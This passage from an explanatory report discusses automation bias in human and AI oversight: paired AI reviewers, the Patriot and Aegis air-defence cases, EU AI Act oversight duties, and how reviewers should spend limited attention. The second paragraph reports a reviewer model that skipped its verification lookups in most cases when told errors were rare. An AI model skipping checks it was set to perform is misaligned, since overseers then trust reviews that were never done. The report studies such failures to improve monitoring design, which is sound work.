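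A second model is most useful if it catches the errors the first tends to miss. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one reviewing system caught 53% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of planted citation errors. A second model paired with that system should check references. It should also work without seeing the first system's verdict or the agent's arguments, as Anthropic's classifier does.

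AI reviewers may also skip checks when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a reviewer model that could look up figures in company accounts to check another AI's draft. When the prompt stated that 2% of drafts contained an error, the model looked up nothing in three out of four cases. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error, so an organization could set a minimum number of checks instead of leaving that to the model.

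### Procedures and training in organizations

The same system can produce very different habits in two organizations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can track aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly or hostile, and fire without a human command, although an operator can stop either system.

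The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile defense system, partly because crews have so little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics described the training as "rote drills". Patriot had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it. In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the attack, but operators approved attacks on targets that Patriot had misidentified.

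The Navy expected its crews to make more of the decisions. Several sailors help identify each radar contact, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty. This approach also failed in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

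The comparison suggests that doctrine and training influence how much people rely on automation, but it isn't an experiment. There were only a few accidents, the two services face different threats, and a review of the Patriot incidents also blamed the system's displays and software. Still, an employer that measures reviewers by speed and makes approval the default should expect something like the Army's result, even if the job description calls for human judgment.

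Overseers also need to feel free to disagree with the system. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, points out that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. A pause or a warning won't help an operator who has already spotted the error but thinks it safer to say nothing.

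### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight in a way that doesn't quite match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design systems that people can oversee effectively and to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

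Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a duty to enable awareness of automation bias leaves out much of what causes it. Providers control the interface, and deployers control workload, training and working conditions. All of these can be improved without making anyone more aware of their own bias, and a provider might try to comply with the duty just by putting a notice in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should require measures that reduce the bias, and that deployers should share this duty to the extent that they control the causes of the bias.

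Vicente and Matute's third experiment supports this view, since the warning did not fully offset the harm from the AI's bad advice.

A duty of awareness is also difficult to enforce, because one bad approval doesn't prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, look at how quickly the overseer approved each case. Proof would usually require many decisions, and people may disagree about the right answer to some of them, such as whether a hiring process was fair. Seeded errors would provide many decisions with known answers, at least for factual mistakes.

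Article 14 may not apply to some systems. Providers can assess for themselves whether a system in a listed area, such as education or credit scoring, is exempt from the high-risk rules. One ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can turn that review into a formality.

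None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The Act sets no minimum catch rate or other measurable standard for effective oversight, and no other general AI law appears to set one. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. The EDPS calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, but gives no threshold and does not offer this as a legal interpretation. Technical standards could fill the gap, although none had appeared when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record which AI-generated outputs people reviewed, how they reviewed them, and what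 defects were found later. These data would be useful, but the proposal includes no pass mark.

Airport screening shows that a measurable standard is possible. Becker and colleagues report that screeners must take remedial training if their monthly score on projected threats falls below a set level.

### Where to spend attention

Most of these remedies take more of the overseer's attention, which is usually the scarcest resource. Suppose a reviewer has two hours for 60 items. A two-minute look at an item catches 30% of errors. Recording a judgment first takes six minutes and catches 60%, but leaves time for only 20 items. If those 20 are chosen at random, the reviewer catches about 60% of a third of the errors, or 20%, compared with 30% from a quick look at everything. The slower method catches more errors only if the chosen items contain more than half of them.

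Friction works best where errors are concentrated or would do the most harm. The AI can help find those places, and some systems are much better at it than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

If the AI alone decides which cases people review, people will miss the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main US food aid program. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met their error target if the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, but only 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When people also reviewed ordinary unflagged cases, the number fell only from 27 to 25.

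The reviewer with 60 items might therefore keep four of the 20 slow checks for items chosen at random. The reviewer then has a fifth less time for the items most likely to be wrong, and most of the random checks will find no errors.
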